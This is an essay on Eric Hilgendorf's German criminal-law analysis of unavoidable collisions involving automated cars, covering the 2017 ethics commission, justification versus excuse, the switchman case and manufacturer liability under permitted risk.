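# Eric Hilgendorf on unavoidable collisions: German criminal law and the 2017 ethics rules for automated driving

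## The ethics commission and the German law on killing in an emergency

Eric Hilgendorf is a German legal scholar who holds the chair for criminal law, criminal procedure, jurisprudence, and information and computer law at the University of Würzburg. Much of his work concerns robots and self-driving cars, including unavoidable collisions, in which a car can no longer stop and every remaining path will injure or kill someone. In 2016 and 2017 he led the group that dealt with such collisions on a federal ethics commission. He starts from the ban on offsetting lives (*Verrechnungsverbot*), which German courts and most German scholars accept. Under this principle, killing an innocent person is unlawful no matter how many lives it saves.

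Lawyers had rarely applied that principle to road accidents. Hilgendorf (2017), in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*, points out that a human driver can normally no longer act consciously in the last second before a crash, so there was little to analyse. Collision-avoidance systems, software that brakes or steers a car away from an obstacle without the driver, change this because they react far faster than people do and somebody has to write their rules beforehand. In his view, leaving the systems out of cars or selecting the victim at random does not avoid the problem, because people are also responsible for choosing not to decide.

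This argument appears in a volume of a book series on robotics and law that Hilgendorf edits with Susanne Beck of Hannover. His Würzburg research centre, RobotRecht ("robot law"), helped produce the volume. He signed its preface on 20 November 2016, seven weeks after the ethics commission began work.

### The commission

The commission was a project of Alexander Dobrindt, then Germany's transport minister. In a magazine interview on 8 September 2016, Dobrindt gave three rules for driverless cars. A car should damage property before it injures people, it should not classify people by size, age and the like, and the manufacturer is liable if something happens. The machine-ethics scholar Wendell Wallach discussed these rules in The Hastings Center's *Imperfect Solutions to Driverless Car Dilemmas* and noted that they did not settle whether a car might drive off a bridge and kill its passengers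 to save a larger number of pedestrians. Dobrindt left such details to the commission.

The ethics commission first met on 30 September 2016. According to its final report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, which the transport ministry (BMVI) published in 2017, its task was to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving". Udo Di Fabio, a law professor at Bonn and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The other thirteen members included professors of law, philosophy and business ethics, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a former federal public prosecutor, the president of the automobile club ADAC and the head of the national consumer federation. The car industry had two seats, held by a member of Daimler's board and Volkswagen's head of research.

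The members split the work among five groups. Hilgendorf led the first, "Situations involving unavoidable harm". The others dealt with data, the human-machine interface, ethical questions beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. The president of acatech, the German academy of engineering, led the fifth group. The full commission held five meetings at the ministry in Berlin and took test drives in experimental cars. In January 2017 it also heard outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke on dilemma situations. According to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the report, with its 20 guidelines, on 20 June 2017.

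### Why an excuse is worth less than a justification

According to one of those guidelines, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully under German criminal law, but not necessarily culpably. This distinction, which may seem odd to readers outside Germany, comes from the order in which German lawyers examine a crime.

Under German criminal law, courts first ask whether the act matches the statutory definition of an offence, such as intentional killing. If it does, the act is unlawful unless a justification, such as self-defence, makes it lawful. If they find no justification, they look for an excuse, which leaves the act unlawful but spares the person who did it from blame and punishment. The defendant goes free either way.

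Whether an act is justified or merely excused matters to the victim. The German Criminal Code defines self-defence as the action necessary to avert a present *unlawful* attack on oneself or another. A justified act is lawful, so the victim has no right of self-defence and must put up with the harm. An excused act is still unlawful, so the victim may fight back, and a bystander may help. The distinction also affects accomplices. The Code punishes anyone who deliberately persuades another person to commit an intentional unlawful act, and it assesses each participant's guilt separately, so the instigator of an excused killing can still face punishment.

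Hilgendorf defends the victim's right to resist even where it leads to grim results. He imagines the captain of a crashing airliner who steers away from a city towards a nearly empty area. The captain does what the law demands, he argues, yet the few people who live there do not have to accept their deaths and would be allowed to shoot the plane down. He adds that someone in the path of a self-driving car usually cannot claim self-defence, because no human being is attacking, but may still dodge or resist and can rely on section 34 of the Criminal Code, the rule on justifying necessity.

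### The switchman

The standard test of these rules is a railway case. Hilgendorf traces it to a 1951 article by the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel, though he has found cases involving switchmen in the German literature as early as 1926. In Hilgendorf's version, a carriage is rolling down a slope towards five workers on the track. A switchman can save them only by diverting it onto a siding, where it will kill one person. The question is whether he may do so.

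English-speaking readers know the switchman case as the trolley problem, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced to moral philosophy in a 1967 article. The commission treated the two names as interchangeable. The German original of its report, BMVI's *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), has "Weichensteller-Fall" (switchman case) where the English version has "trolley problem". Philosophers who ask whether the switchman may act usually expect a yes or a no, but German law allows a third answer.

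If he throws the switch, he does so knowing that the person on the siding will die, so the act meets the definition of intentional killing, however much he regrets it. The only justification that might apply is justifying necessity under Section 34, which requires a present danger to life or another legal interest and no other way of averting it. Both conditions are met here. But the conflicting interests must also be weighed, and the act is lawful only if "the protected interest substantially outweighs the one interfered with".

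The defence fails here. Hilgendorf explains why using the example of a car that can kill either three people or one, and the same reasoning applies to the railway case. Under German law each individual life is a supreme value, so neither three lives nor five count for more than one. He notes that, strictly speaking, judges may weigh life against life, but they may not conclude that many lives, even a hundred thousand, outweigh one.

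If section 34 justified the switchman's act, the lone worker on the siding would have a legal duty to stand still and die for the other five. Hilgendorf thinks no humane legal order can impose such a duty. He bases this view on the constitution of 1949, whose framers, after National Socialism, deliberately put the individual rather than the community at the centre of the law. He accepts his critics' point that this idea of human dignity has a particular European history, but replies that this does not make it valid only in Europe, and that Article 1 of the constitution makes it binding in Germany in any case. Nearly all German criminal lawyers agree that the act is not justified, and even in the older literature few writers would have allowed a justification.

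So the killing is unlawful, and the switchman needs an excuse. The one in the Code is excusing necessity, section 35, which protects a person who acts unlawfully to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty from "themselves, a relative or close person". If the switchman's daughter were among the five, he could invoke it. The excuse depends on his tie to the people he saves, because the law does not require people to stay calm while their own children die. Nothing in the wording of section 35 makes it depend on how many he saves. The law does require more of those who caused the danger themselves or who have a special legal duty to face it. If all six people on the tracks are strangers to him, he cannot invoke section 35.

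The remaining possibility is the supra-statutory excuse, which parliament never enacted but lawyers discuss for people who kill some strangers to save more. Hilgendorf writes that the more innocent people are about to die, the stronger the psychological pressure to save the greater number, and that criminal law can take account of this pressure without approving the choice. The number of lives can therefore affect whether the switchman is to blame, and he may go unpunished. The killing is still unlawful, so the worker on the siding, had he seen what was coming, would have been within his rights to stop him by force.

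### The doctors and the airliner

Because the excuse has no statutory basis, it depends heavily on precedent. Hilgendorf relies on a precedent from the years after the Second World War, when German courts tried doctors for their part in the National Socialist murder of psychiatric patients. Heads of asylums argued in their defence that they had given up some patients to save considerably more.

In one of these trials, at Münster in the late 1940s, three doctors were accused of taking part in the killing of about a thousand people. They had kept some patients off the lists, and the trial court acquitted them on the ground of supra-statutory necessity, citing a conflict of duties and a weighing of interests. The Supreme Court for the British Zone rejected that reasoning because human lives are of equal worth as legal interests. But it allowed that a personal ground might exempt the doctors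 from punishment if the trial court could establish certain facts.

This is the same pattern as the switchman case, but with real defendants. Hilgendorf cites the post-war decisions twice, once as authority for the ban on offsetting lives and once for the excuse. Their support for the excuse is somewhat weak. A "personal ground" for withholding punishment is vaguer than a recognised excuse with settled conditions, and the doctors had time to think about what they were doing inside a state programme of murder. It is hard to say how much of this applies to a stranger at a railway switch, let alone to a driver with half a second left.

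The second precedent, more recent and much better known, concerns the Aviation Security Act, which Germany passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after an armed man in a stolen aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district in January 2003. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if the circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it to destroy human lives and nothing else would avert the danger. Six complainants challenged the provision, arguing that they flew often and could be on board such a plane. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), eight judges (Di Fabio was not among them) declared the provision void.

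The court had two reasons. The first was that the federation lacked the power to use military weapons in what was legally disaster relief. The second, which matters here, was human dignity. The court held that passengers and crew on a hijacked plane can do nothing to escape, and that a state that shoots them down kills them as a means of saving others and so treats them as mere objects.

The judges called the idea that passengers consent to this risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last, and nobody on the ground can be sure the passengers will die. They held that describing the passengers as part of the weapon treats them as things. The state must protect the people in the target area, they said, but only by means the constitution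 allows. The judges left open whether citizens might ever have to give their lives to save the state from destruction, since a hijacking of this kind does not threaten the state's existence.

The Federal Constitutional Court saw no such objection to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, because attackers bring the consequences on themselves and can avert them by turning back. The prohibition therefore protects innocent people from being used for the benefit of others and does not rest on a general rule that the state may never kill.

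Hilgendorf writes that the judgment did not end the debate on weighing life against life, and that many questions remain unsettled, especially in criminal law. He quotes a leading commentary on the Criminal Code, according to which lawyers often stress the ban on quantifying human life but seldom examine it.

The judgment supports Hilgendorf on the main point. The Federal Constitutional Court stated expressly that it did not need to decide how criminal law would judge a shoot-down that someone had ordered and carried out anyway. It held that the legislator may neither authorise such a killing nor classify it as lawful. This rules out a statutory justification but leaves open whether the killing could be excused. The court's reasoning also concerns what the state owes to the people in its power. A switchman or a car maker is not the state, so a criminal lawyer who wants to hold them to the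 same ban has to find it in section 34, as Hilgendorf does.

Hilgendorf overstates the ruling in a footnote, where he writes that the court hinted at a solution like that of the doctors' trials, an excuse for the soldier who fires. In the sentence that mentions criminal law, the judges declined to answer the question. The public seems more willing to answer it. On 17 October 2016, German television broadcast the film of Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, about a soldier who shoots down a hijacked airliner. About 86 percent of the viewers who voted chose acquittal, according to press reports that Hilgendorf cites. The vote could not show whether they thought the soldier had acted lawfully or only excused him, since a court would acquit in both cases.

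Hilgendorf accepts that killing the passengers, the patients or the worker on the siding wrongs them, and he wants it to remain unlawful. But he disputes the inference that the law must therefore treat one wrongful death and five as equally wrong, arguing that wrong comes in degrees.

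## Steering towards fewer victims: two collision cases

Hilgendorf develops this idea in "Autonomes Fahren im Dilemma", his chapter in the 2017 volume. An English version, "The dilemma of autonomous driving", appeared in *Digitization and the Law*, which he edited with Feldle. His argument rests mainly on two invented collisions. In both, the car can kill one person instead of several, but he wants it to do so in only one.

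In the first case, a car with a collision-avoidance system is speeding towards the scene of an accident. Three badly injured people lie unconscious on the road. A fourth, whom Hilgendorf calls D, has dragged himself to the roadside and is clinging to a post. The car can no longer stop, and it will almost certainly kill the three unless it swerves, which will kill D. Hilgendorf says it should not swerve.

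The second case takes place in town, on a stretch of road too narrow for the car to get past an obstacle. Three children jump out in front of the car. If it doesn't steer, its right wing will hit two of them and its left wing the third. If it steers right, it will hit only the two, and if it steers left, only the one. Hilgendorf says that in this case the car must steer left.

He considers all of these outcomes unlawful. The child on the left has no duty to die for the other two, just as D has no duty to die for the three on the road. Gradation of wrong (*Abstufung im Unrecht*) is a rule for choosing among unlawful outcomes. If innocent people have to die, as few as possible should die. Hilgendorf uses "innocent" to mean anyone without a special duty to bear danger, which leaves out attackers, soldiers and rescue workers.

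### What separates D from the children

Hilgendorf's answer relies on the idea of shared danger (*symmetrische Gefahrengemeinschaft*). All three children were in the car's path before the software did anything. The danger to them need not have been acute at that point, as long as it was basically equal. When people share a danger in this way, the car should do the least harm.

D was not in this position, because the car threatened only the other three. A new steering command would take away D's chance of survival and give it to them. Hilgendorf thinks such a redistribution is incompatible with a legal order that treats the individual as its highest value. In his closing theses, he extends the ban to serious injury, so the car should not expose people who were safe to that risk either.

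He is less sure about D than about the children. He writes only that there is much to be said for this solution, and he admits that popular morality is not quite clear on the point. In a footnote he compares the case to the "fat man" version of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Many people who would throw a switch refuse to push. The comparison is poor, because the bystander needs the heavy man's body to stop the trolley, whereas the three on the road would also survive if D were not there. D is much closer to the worker on the siding in the switchman case.

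The children's case is also easier than it looks. The child on the left dies whether the car goes straight or left, so steering left saves two children without killing anyone who would otherwise have lived, and we can prefer it without comparing numbers. Numbers matter only in the choice between left and right, where different children die. For that choice, Hilgendorf has to show that the law may count victims at all.

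### Why the law may count

Jan C. Joerden, a criminal lawyer at Frankfurt (Oder), states the usual German view in almost mathematical terms in *Zum Einsatz von Algorithmen in Notstandslagen*, another chapter of the same volume. If one human life is infinitely valuable, five lives are worth five times infinity, which is still infinity. Taken literally, this formula allows no degrees of wrong.

Hilgendorf starts from the same high value of the individual and reaches the opposite result. He argues that because each person matters so much, the law cannot treat the two additional deaths as negligible when three people die instead of one. The individual's high value therefore means that the law may not approve any of the killings and must also keep their number down.

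He supports this with two imaginary programmers. One hates people and writes an algorithm that always kills as many as possible. Hardly anyone would call that program morally faultless, but someone who really believed that lives cannot be counted would have no reason to object. The other writes an algorithm that kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it. Hilgendorf calls it "Bavaria-friendly" and hopes that it will make even stubborn opponents of counting think again.

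The second example is funnier but proves less. Hilgendorf explains in a footnote that people dislike the algorithm largely because it treats them unequally depending on where they are. Someone north of the Main can object to that unequal treatment without counting lives. The first programmer treats everyone alike, so the objection to that program has to be about the number of deaths, or at least the higher risk to everyone on the road.

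Hilgendorf uses the crashing airliner for the same purpose. He holds that the captain has a legal duty, not just a moral one, to steer for the nearly empty area. A strict ban on counting victims would leave the captain free to steer for the city.

He also points out that the number of lives already matters in several areas of German law. Courts may consider the number of people killed when sentencing, and he thinks they should. Police officers must use the mildest effective means. If they can carry out a necessary operation in two equally effective ways, one endangering one bystander and the other five, they must choose the way that endangers one. They may not even bomb a whole group of terrorists if an equally safe method would kill fewer. He mentions writers who consider an order binding if it sends soldiers to certain death to save a larger number, and the debate on how to distribute scarce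 medical resources.

Of these examples, sentencing supports him best, since a court that punishes three killings more severely than one has already accepted that unlawful killing comes in degrees. The police example concerns danger to bystanders, and Hilgendorf only asks whether the same rule should apply when they are certain to die. After the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment, parliament could hardly authorise either operation in that case, so police law does not readily answer his question. Hilgendorf also considers a lifeguard who can rescue either one child or a group of three. He thinks the lifeguard should probably help the group, but concedes that criminal lawyers have not settled the question.

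### Chance, personal traits, probability and helmets

A programmer who does not want to choose among the three children could use a random generator. Hilgendorf finds this unconvincing, though perhaps defensible. The result might be the path that kills all three when two could have lived, and he asks who would explain that to the parents. Letting each driver set the car's preferences in advance would only shift the problem to the drivers.

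A lottery only between left and right would avoid the first objection, because it could never result in all three children dying. It would also give each child the same chance of survival. Hilgendorf's only arguments against this version are the argument from numbers and his general point that someone is responsible for choosing to leave the outcome to chance.

Joerden rejects random choice for a different reason. He accepts a lottery when two equally suitable patients need one donor heart, because giving it to either is lawful. He thinks that in a collision, one path is lawful and the other unlawful, so a random generator that picks between them is as unacceptable as one that decides whether a car drives through town at 50 or 100 kilometres an hour.

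Hilgendorf argues that the constitution forbids considering age, sex, ethnic origin or state of health, even where the danger is shared. The commission's rule 9 also forbids considering personal features. The probability of injury is different. Suppose the car would probably not kill two injured people on the road if it stayed on course, but would almost certainly kill a pedestrian if it swerved. Most people would want the car to take this difference in risk into account, and section 34 expressly mentions the degree of danger.

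Hilgendorf expects that for the foreseeable future nobody will be able to give exact probabilities of injury in a real accident. Programmers will have to rely on rough terms such as "almost certain" or "more likely than", so he does not offer a precise rule. If the choice is between almost certainly killing one person and putting one or two others in slight danger, he prefers the slight danger, even when lives are at stake on both sides.

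In his example, both of his principles lead to the same result, because the pedestrian was safe and is also the one most likely to die. The principles conflict if the people on the road will certainly die and the pedestrian would run only a small risk. Swerving is then better in terms of probability, but it would expose someone who was safe to a deadly risk, which goes against the ban on redistribution. Hilgendorf does not say which principle should prevail, and this kind of collision seems at least as likely as one in which every death is certain.

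A similar problem arises when a car must hit one of two cyclists and only one wears a helmet. Keeping the harm low would mean hitting the cyclist with the helmet, who is better protected, but this would punish the careful cyclist and encourage others to ride without one. Hitting the cyclist without a helmet as a penalty for carelessness is no better. Hilgendorf notes that a collision-avoidance system can look like a targeting system to the person it steers towards.

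Hilgendorf's solution has two parts. A manoeuvre that would certainly or almost certainly kill an unprotected person remains impermissible, and road-safety education must play no role. In practice, this seems to mean that a helmet counts against its wearer in the gravest cases. In all other cases, the car could ignore helmets and take whichever path makes a collision less likely. He presents this second part as only one of several defensible policies.

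### Is driving straight on an omission?

Joerden would also keep the car on course in a case like D's, but he thinks this is lawful. In his example, a car carrying five people rolls out of a garage drive into the path of a self-driving car, which can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath and killing a child. He argues that the software must do what the law would require of a human driver. A human driver may not kill the child, so the self-driving car stays on course and the five people die.

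His argument depends on the difference between acting and omitting to act. The duty not to kill the child is a duty to refrain, whereas the duty to rescue the five is a duty to act. If they conflict and the interests are of equal value, the duty to refrain takes precedence. Joerden shows that this is a separate premise by changing the numbers in the switchman case to five on each track. Nobody then has to weigh many lives against few, so the ban on offsetting lives no longer matters, but German law still forbids the switchman to throw the switch.

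To apply this to a moving car, Joerden has to show that driving on is an omission. He asks how someone would fulfil the duty not to drive on. A person can obey a prohibition such as "do not turn round" by doing nothing, but a driver who must not drive on has to take a foot off the accelerator and brake. He concludes that this duty is really a duty to act, and that driving on and killing the five is therefore homicide by omitting to swerve.

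The priority of refraining rests on the idea that nobody should end up better off in an emergency at the expense of an innocent third person. Joerden illustrates this with a heart surgeon who kills a patient and uses the heart to save the surgeon's own son. If acting and failing to act counted equally, the surgeon would be free to choose between killing the patient and letting the son die.

Hilgendorf replies that a car which drives straight into someone injures that person by an act, because otherwise most injuries in road traffic would be omissions. A marksman can usually aim to one side too, but nobody would call a deliberate hit an omission. Hilgendorf adds that going straight on is a special case, because at a fork the car may have to go either left into one person or right into another.

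He also considers whether someone who treats driving on as an omission could rely on a conflict of duties, the justification for a person who has several duties to act and can fulfil only one. He doubts that this defence, developed for human beings, can simply be transferred to machines. He prefers to start from the victims, whose rights to life and bodily integrity the car violates whichever way it goes. This part of the reply does not really affect Joerden's argument, because Joerden also rejects the defence and gives the programmer no choice between the two paths.

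Hilgendorf has the better argument on the classification, because software that steers, accelerates and brakes throughout the journey is hardly doing nothing when it holds its course. But Joerden's reason for preferring to refrain is very close to Hilgendorf's reason for sparing D. Both would stop someone from passing a danger on to a person who was safe. They disagree about the deaths of the three on the road, which Joerden considers lawful and Hilgendorf considers a wrong.

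### What the car cannot know

A car can count innocent victims only if it can identify who is innocent. Mitsch (2018), a professor of criminal law at Potsdam, regards this as the most serious gap in the debate in his published lecture *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*. A car can detect one person on the left and a group on the right, but it will hardly be able to identify who caused the danger, who agrees to bear it or who is attacking whom, although these facts can decide whether a killing is lawful.

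In one example, a car must swerve to save its occupants. A four-year-old who has run after a ball is on one side, and the child's mother is on the other, signalling desperately for the car to hit her. A human driver could understand her signal and respond. Mitsch thinks consent and necessity together would justify killing the mother, while killing the child would be unlawful. In another example, a man at the roadside is pointing a loaded pistol at someone across the street. If he is a murderer, running him over may be lawful defence of the victim, but he could also be a police officer making an arrest.

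These cases do not refute gradation of wrong, which Hilgendorf limits to innocent people. They show that the car may apply it to people it does not cover, and that not every fatal collision is a choice between two wrongs. Mothers who offer their lives and gunmen at the kerb are even rarer than the collisions themselves, but pedestrians who cause the danger by stepping out drunk are not.

Mitsch further objects that section 34 requires a present danger, which does not yet exist when the programmer writes the code. He adds that the programmer creates the danger to the person whom the car will one day steer towards. Since Hilgendorf denies that section 34 justifies any of these killings, the objection applies mainly to writers who want to use it.

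Mitsch's point about the victim's right to resist is more awkward for Hilgendorf. In Mitsch's example, a self-driving car is heading for an unconscious man and can avoid him only by killing pedestrians on either side. A lorry driver turns in from a side street, rams the car and crushes it, saving the man but killing the people in the car. The lorry driver can be acquitted of unlawful killing only if the collision defended the man against an unlawful human attack. But the car's occupants are not attacking anyone, since they are allowed to read or sleep and have no duty to watch the road.

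Mitsch concludes that self-driving cars leave potential victims with weaker rights of defence than they have against a human driver. Hilgendorf refers the victim instead to section 34, which covers someone who dodges or wrecks an empty car. It does not cover the lorry driver, because under section 34 one life never outweighs another. The worker on the siding could stop the switchman by force because the switchman's action was unlawful. Calling the car's action unlawful therefore gives its victim less protection than that worker had.

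### How near does the car have to be?

Neither Joerden nor Mitsch examines shared danger. The test that follows is this report's own. It starts from a footnote on the crashing airliner in Hilgendorf's chapter. If the plane is heading for the city, the few people in the nearly empty area seem to be in D's position, since they are safe until the captain turns. Hilgendorf answers that as long as the plane is far from any possible point of impact, one can generally call the danger "normatively equal". Both groups share the danger, so the captain must spare the larger one.

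Suppose the car, too, is far away when its brakes fail, at the top of a long hill, with the three injured people lying half a kilometre below and D at the roadside. D is then, like the people in the empty area, off the vehicle's present course but within its reach. By the footnote's reasoning, the danger is shared and the car must steer towards D, but it must not do so if it is thirty metres before the accident, even with the same four people in the same places. The result depends on when the software selects a course, so a programmer could obtain either answer by making it do so early or late.

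Hilgendorf could reply that such hills are rare. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers about 28 metres a second, and if its brakes work, a collision usually becomes unavoidable only in the last second or two, when the car is already near. This reply would settle the question for most real accidents, but it does not explain why distance should matter to D, who dies for the others either way.

The car's present course can also be unclear. At the fork Hilgendorf mentions, neither road is straight on, so the person on the left and the person on the right presumably share the danger. But if the navigation system had already set a route along the left-hand road, one could just as well say that only the person on the left was ever at risk.

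Each way of repairing the criterion has a drawback. If only people on the present course count as endangered, D is protected at any distance, but so are the people in the nearly empty area, and a captain whose plane is heading for the city may not turn it away. If everyone within reach counts, the captain may turn, but D counts as endangered too, and the ban on redistribution no longer protects anyone. One could also say that people who keep off the road have a stronger claim to be left alone. That would fit the version of the case in which Hilgendorf makes D a passing pedestrian, but in another version D has escaped from the same wrecked car as the three people on the road.

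Hevelke and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, in their 2015 article *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, start from an even earlier point, when the car is programmed. Nobody knows then who the victims will be, so a program that minimises their number can be in everyone's interest, much like vaccination. On this view, all road users share the danger and D has no special claim. Joerden objects that nobody programs a vaccine to kill a particular person in order to save others. He adds that someone who plants a time bomb cannot excuse himself by saying he didn't know who would be passing when it went off.

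The rule for the three children passes the test, because they are all in the car's path whenever the software decides. The rule for D needs a better justification than whether the danger is equal or unequal. Joerden's principle that refraining takes priority over acting would provide one, but it would also require the captain to let the plane fall on the city.

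## Whether the manufacturer is liable for a death

Hilgendorf uses both invented collisions and a real accident, known as the Aschaffenburg case, in his lectures. In 2012 a driver near this Bavarian town had a stroke and lost consciousness. His car had a lane-keeping assistant, which steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane. The car therefore stayed on the road until it reached a built-up area, where it killed a young mother and her child. Without the assistant, the car would probably have left the road before reaching the built-up area.

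The assistant had worked as designed, and nobody can blame an unconscious driver for failing to brake, which leaves the question of the manufacturer's liability. Hilgendorf uses the case to explain that technology is never completely safe. "Accidents are unavoidable", he told the trade journalist Gelowicz (2018) in *Autos verklagen?*. If people want to use technology anyway, the law has to define how far a manufacturer's criminal liability goes, and he considers this probably the most important practical legal problem of automated driving.

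Under civil law, victims' families can claim damages from whoever operates the car, even if the operator was not at fault, but criminal law allows no punishment without guilt. In *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller*, his chapter in the 2017 volume, the Würzburg criminal lawyer Frank Peter Schuster rules out all possible defendants except the manufacturers and developers. People in a fully automated car cannot control it, and starting a car that the authorities have approved is not negligent. Punishing the car itself makes no sense, since a computer has no will of its own and cannot experience a penalty as something bad.

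Brian Valerius of Bayreuth explains in *Sorgfaltspflichten beim autonomen Fahren* that manufacturers' duties come largely from civil product liability. A manufacturer must avoid faults in design and production, give proper instructions, monitor the product after the sale and recall it if necessary. An avoidable programming error or poor protection against hackers could make a manufacturer guilty of negligent homicide, but only if the product fell short of the state of science and technology when it went on sale. Following written industry standards is a sign of sufficient care but does not prove it, because the standards may be out of date.

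### Permitted risk

Hilgendorf assesses the making of the system and the later death separately. The death is unlawful because it violated the victim's right to life. Whether the manufacturer was negligent depends on how it behaved when developing and installing the system. A manufacturer who took all the care the law requires has not acted wrongly, and so needs no excuse.

How much care the law requires depends on permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), the risk that the law accepts because an activity is useful. Hilgendorf takes the idea from the criminal lawyer Karl Binding, who analysed it in detail in 1919. According to Binding, the more indispensable an activity is to the person concerned, to part of society or to the state, the more risk people may take in carrying it out. But nobody may create more risk than the activity requires.

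Hilgendorf admits that societies set this limit by custom as well as by weighing benefits against drawbacks. He uses custom to explain why shops could sell spirits while the state banned cannabis.

Hilgendorf mainly compares collision-avoidance systems to airbags and seat belts. Both save many lives and occasionally kill someone, yet nobody prosecutes the manufacturers as long as they make these devices as safe as the state of the art allows. German law even requires drivers to wear seat belts. Hilgendorf argues that the same standard of liability must apply to manufacturers of collision-avoidance systems, which will prevent far more harm than they cause.

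The airbag comparison is weak because an airbag that kills usually kills someone it was there to protect, whereas a collision-avoidance system may steer the car into someone who gained nothing from the journey. Hilgendorf's other examples, powerful engines and hard metal bodywork, fit better because they also endanger people outside the car, but unlike a collision-avoidance system, they don't contain a rule about whom to hit.

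Permitted risk also requires the manufacturer to do everything technically possible and reasonable to prevent harm during programming and installation. Afterwards it must monitor the systems, have them serviced regularly and improve them where possible, which Hilgendorf expects to happen mainly through software updates. Any risk beyond what is strictly necessary remains blameworthy. He links this duty to gradation of wrong because the manufacturer, too, must keep the wrong as small as possible.

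Before an accident like the one in Aschaffenburg, a manufacturer might not have considered that a car could stay in its lane while its driver was unconscious. Once the accident is known, the manufacturer has to look for a remedy, such as a system that detects when the driver no longer responds and stops the car. If a reasonable remedy existed and the manufacturer went on selling the old version, it could hardly rely on permitted risk.

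What counts as reasonable is less clear. Hilgendorf writes that a manufacturer need not spend so much on safety that it endangers its competitiveness, let alone its existence. Taken literally, this would let an industry set itself a low standard if every company spent little on safety. He adds that the state must still protect its citizens adequately from new technology, so the legislature would have to raise the standard for all companies at once.

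Society's acceptance of a risk does not oblige anyone to accept being killed by it. Germany permits motor traffic knowing that people will die, but this does not make any particular death on the road lawful. The person in the car's path therefore keeps the right to resist, even if the manufacturer did everything right. It is also possible that nobody is punishable. Susanne Beck, in *Das Dilemma-Problem und die Fahrlässigkeitsdogmatik*, concedes that victims and society may find this hard to accept, but thinks they must accept it if they want the benefits of automated cars.

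### Near-certainty and intent

Hilgendorf uses permitted risk to limit only negligence, so it would not help a programmer who killed intentionally. In German law, recognising that a death is possible and accepting it can be enough for intent, even without a wish to kill. Schuster finds it hard to deny that developers do this, because although each car is very unlikely to have a fatal accident, they write the emergency rules for that accident. He thinks someone who deliberately programs a car to hit a cyclist rather than a group of small children could face a charge of manslaughter and several years in prison.

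In a footnote, Hilgendorf accepts that such systems are statistically almost certain to harm people. But he argues that manufacturers and programmers do not intend this harm, because nobody knows beforehand when and where the accidents will happen or who the victims will be.

That answer is weak, because Joerden's man with the time bomb does not know his victims either, and nobody doubts his intent. The programmer differs from him because the software makes the roads safer overall, while the bomb only creates danger. This is a good reason to treat them differently, but it concerns the usefulness of the risk, not what the programmer knows.

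Schuster offers a way to apply this reason even where there is intent. He suggests that a program that lowers everyone's risk of becoming a victim creates no danger that the law disapproves of. The death would then not be legally attributable to the programmer, even if the programmer accepted it. He calls this only a conceivable approach. It would protect manufacturers better than the argument in Hilgendorf's footnote, but only if the program lowers the risk for everyone, including people like D at the roadside.

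### Could the car have been programmed differently?

In a 2016 article that Hilgendorf discusses at length, Armin Engländer, another criminal lawyer, objected to the use of permitted risk. According to Hilgendorf, Engländer accepts permitted risk only if the activity is generally useful and the person could not have prevented the harm in the particular case without giving up the activity altogether. Engländer thinks the second condition is not met, because different programming could "very easily" have prevented the death.

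Hilgendorf replies that Engländer is discussing the user of the car at this point, and the user cannot reprogram it. Users can prevent the system from intervening only by leaving the car at home. They also cannot foresee the particular accident, so they are not negligent and do not need to rely on permitted risk. Hilgendorf adds that Engländer later accepts a permitted risk for the manufacturer under certain conditions, although the manufacturer could have changed the program.

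This settles the matter for users but not for manufacturers, to whom the objection applies much better. An airbag manufacturer cannot prevent the rare fatal injury without giving up airbags, whereas a programmer can save any particular victim by writing a different rule. In a real dilemma, though, someone else would die under that rule, so the programmer can choose between deaths but cannot prevent them all. If Engländer's second condition is that not every death can be prevented, the programmer meets it. If everyone would have survived under another program, there was no dilemma, and the manufacturer may well have been negligent.

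Beck points out that hardly anyone would ever be liable for a self-driving car if liability required the exact accident to be foreseeable. If it were enough to foresee that some dilemma will happen somewhere, nobody could build or use one. She therefore considers how likely and how serious the harm is when determining the necessary care, rather than letting foreseeability decide liability. On her view, drivers know in general that their cars can get into such dilemmas, but they can rely on permitted risk once the state has approved the cars.

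### A decision at a desk

Beck also argues that neither section 35 nor the supra-statutory excuse can apply when a programmer writes the rule, even though an excuse might spare the switchman. The switchman sees people about to die and has seconds to act, while a programmer decides months or years earlier, calmly and in no danger, and usually has no personal tie to the people who will be in the car. Schuster agrees with Beck, and doubts that the car industry would want to rely on excuses anyway.

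This does not contradict Hilgendorf, who wants to protect manufacturers by denying that they were negligent, not by excusing them. But it makes permitted risk much more important to his view, and Beck doubts that lawyers can already say what permitted risk covers. She wrote in 2016, when Germany had no approval rules for fully autonomous cars. She argues that society then accepted a human deciding how such a collision ends, but not yet a machine. Until a standard develops, courts could convict someone for an accident that later generations would accept in exchange for safer roads.

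Her factors for setting the standard include who benefits from the cars, how well those involved can control them, and whether they have used every means of reducing the risk. She thinks bystanders should have to bear less risk than users, who chose it. In the meantime, she wants courts to be cautious about punishing and developers to be cautious about creating dangers they cannot control. Like Hilgendorf, she holds programmers responsible even if they leave the decision to chance, but she thinks there should be no conviction in cases of doubt.

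Hilgendorf agrees that a democratic society has to negotiate which risks it permits. He wants the debate to consider how large and how probable the harm is, how it can be prevented and whether it is irreversible. But he is more confident than Beck about the result. In his closing theses he states that developing and installing these systems is not negligent, because their benefits more than outweigh the risks, though manufacturers must design them to do as little harm as possible.

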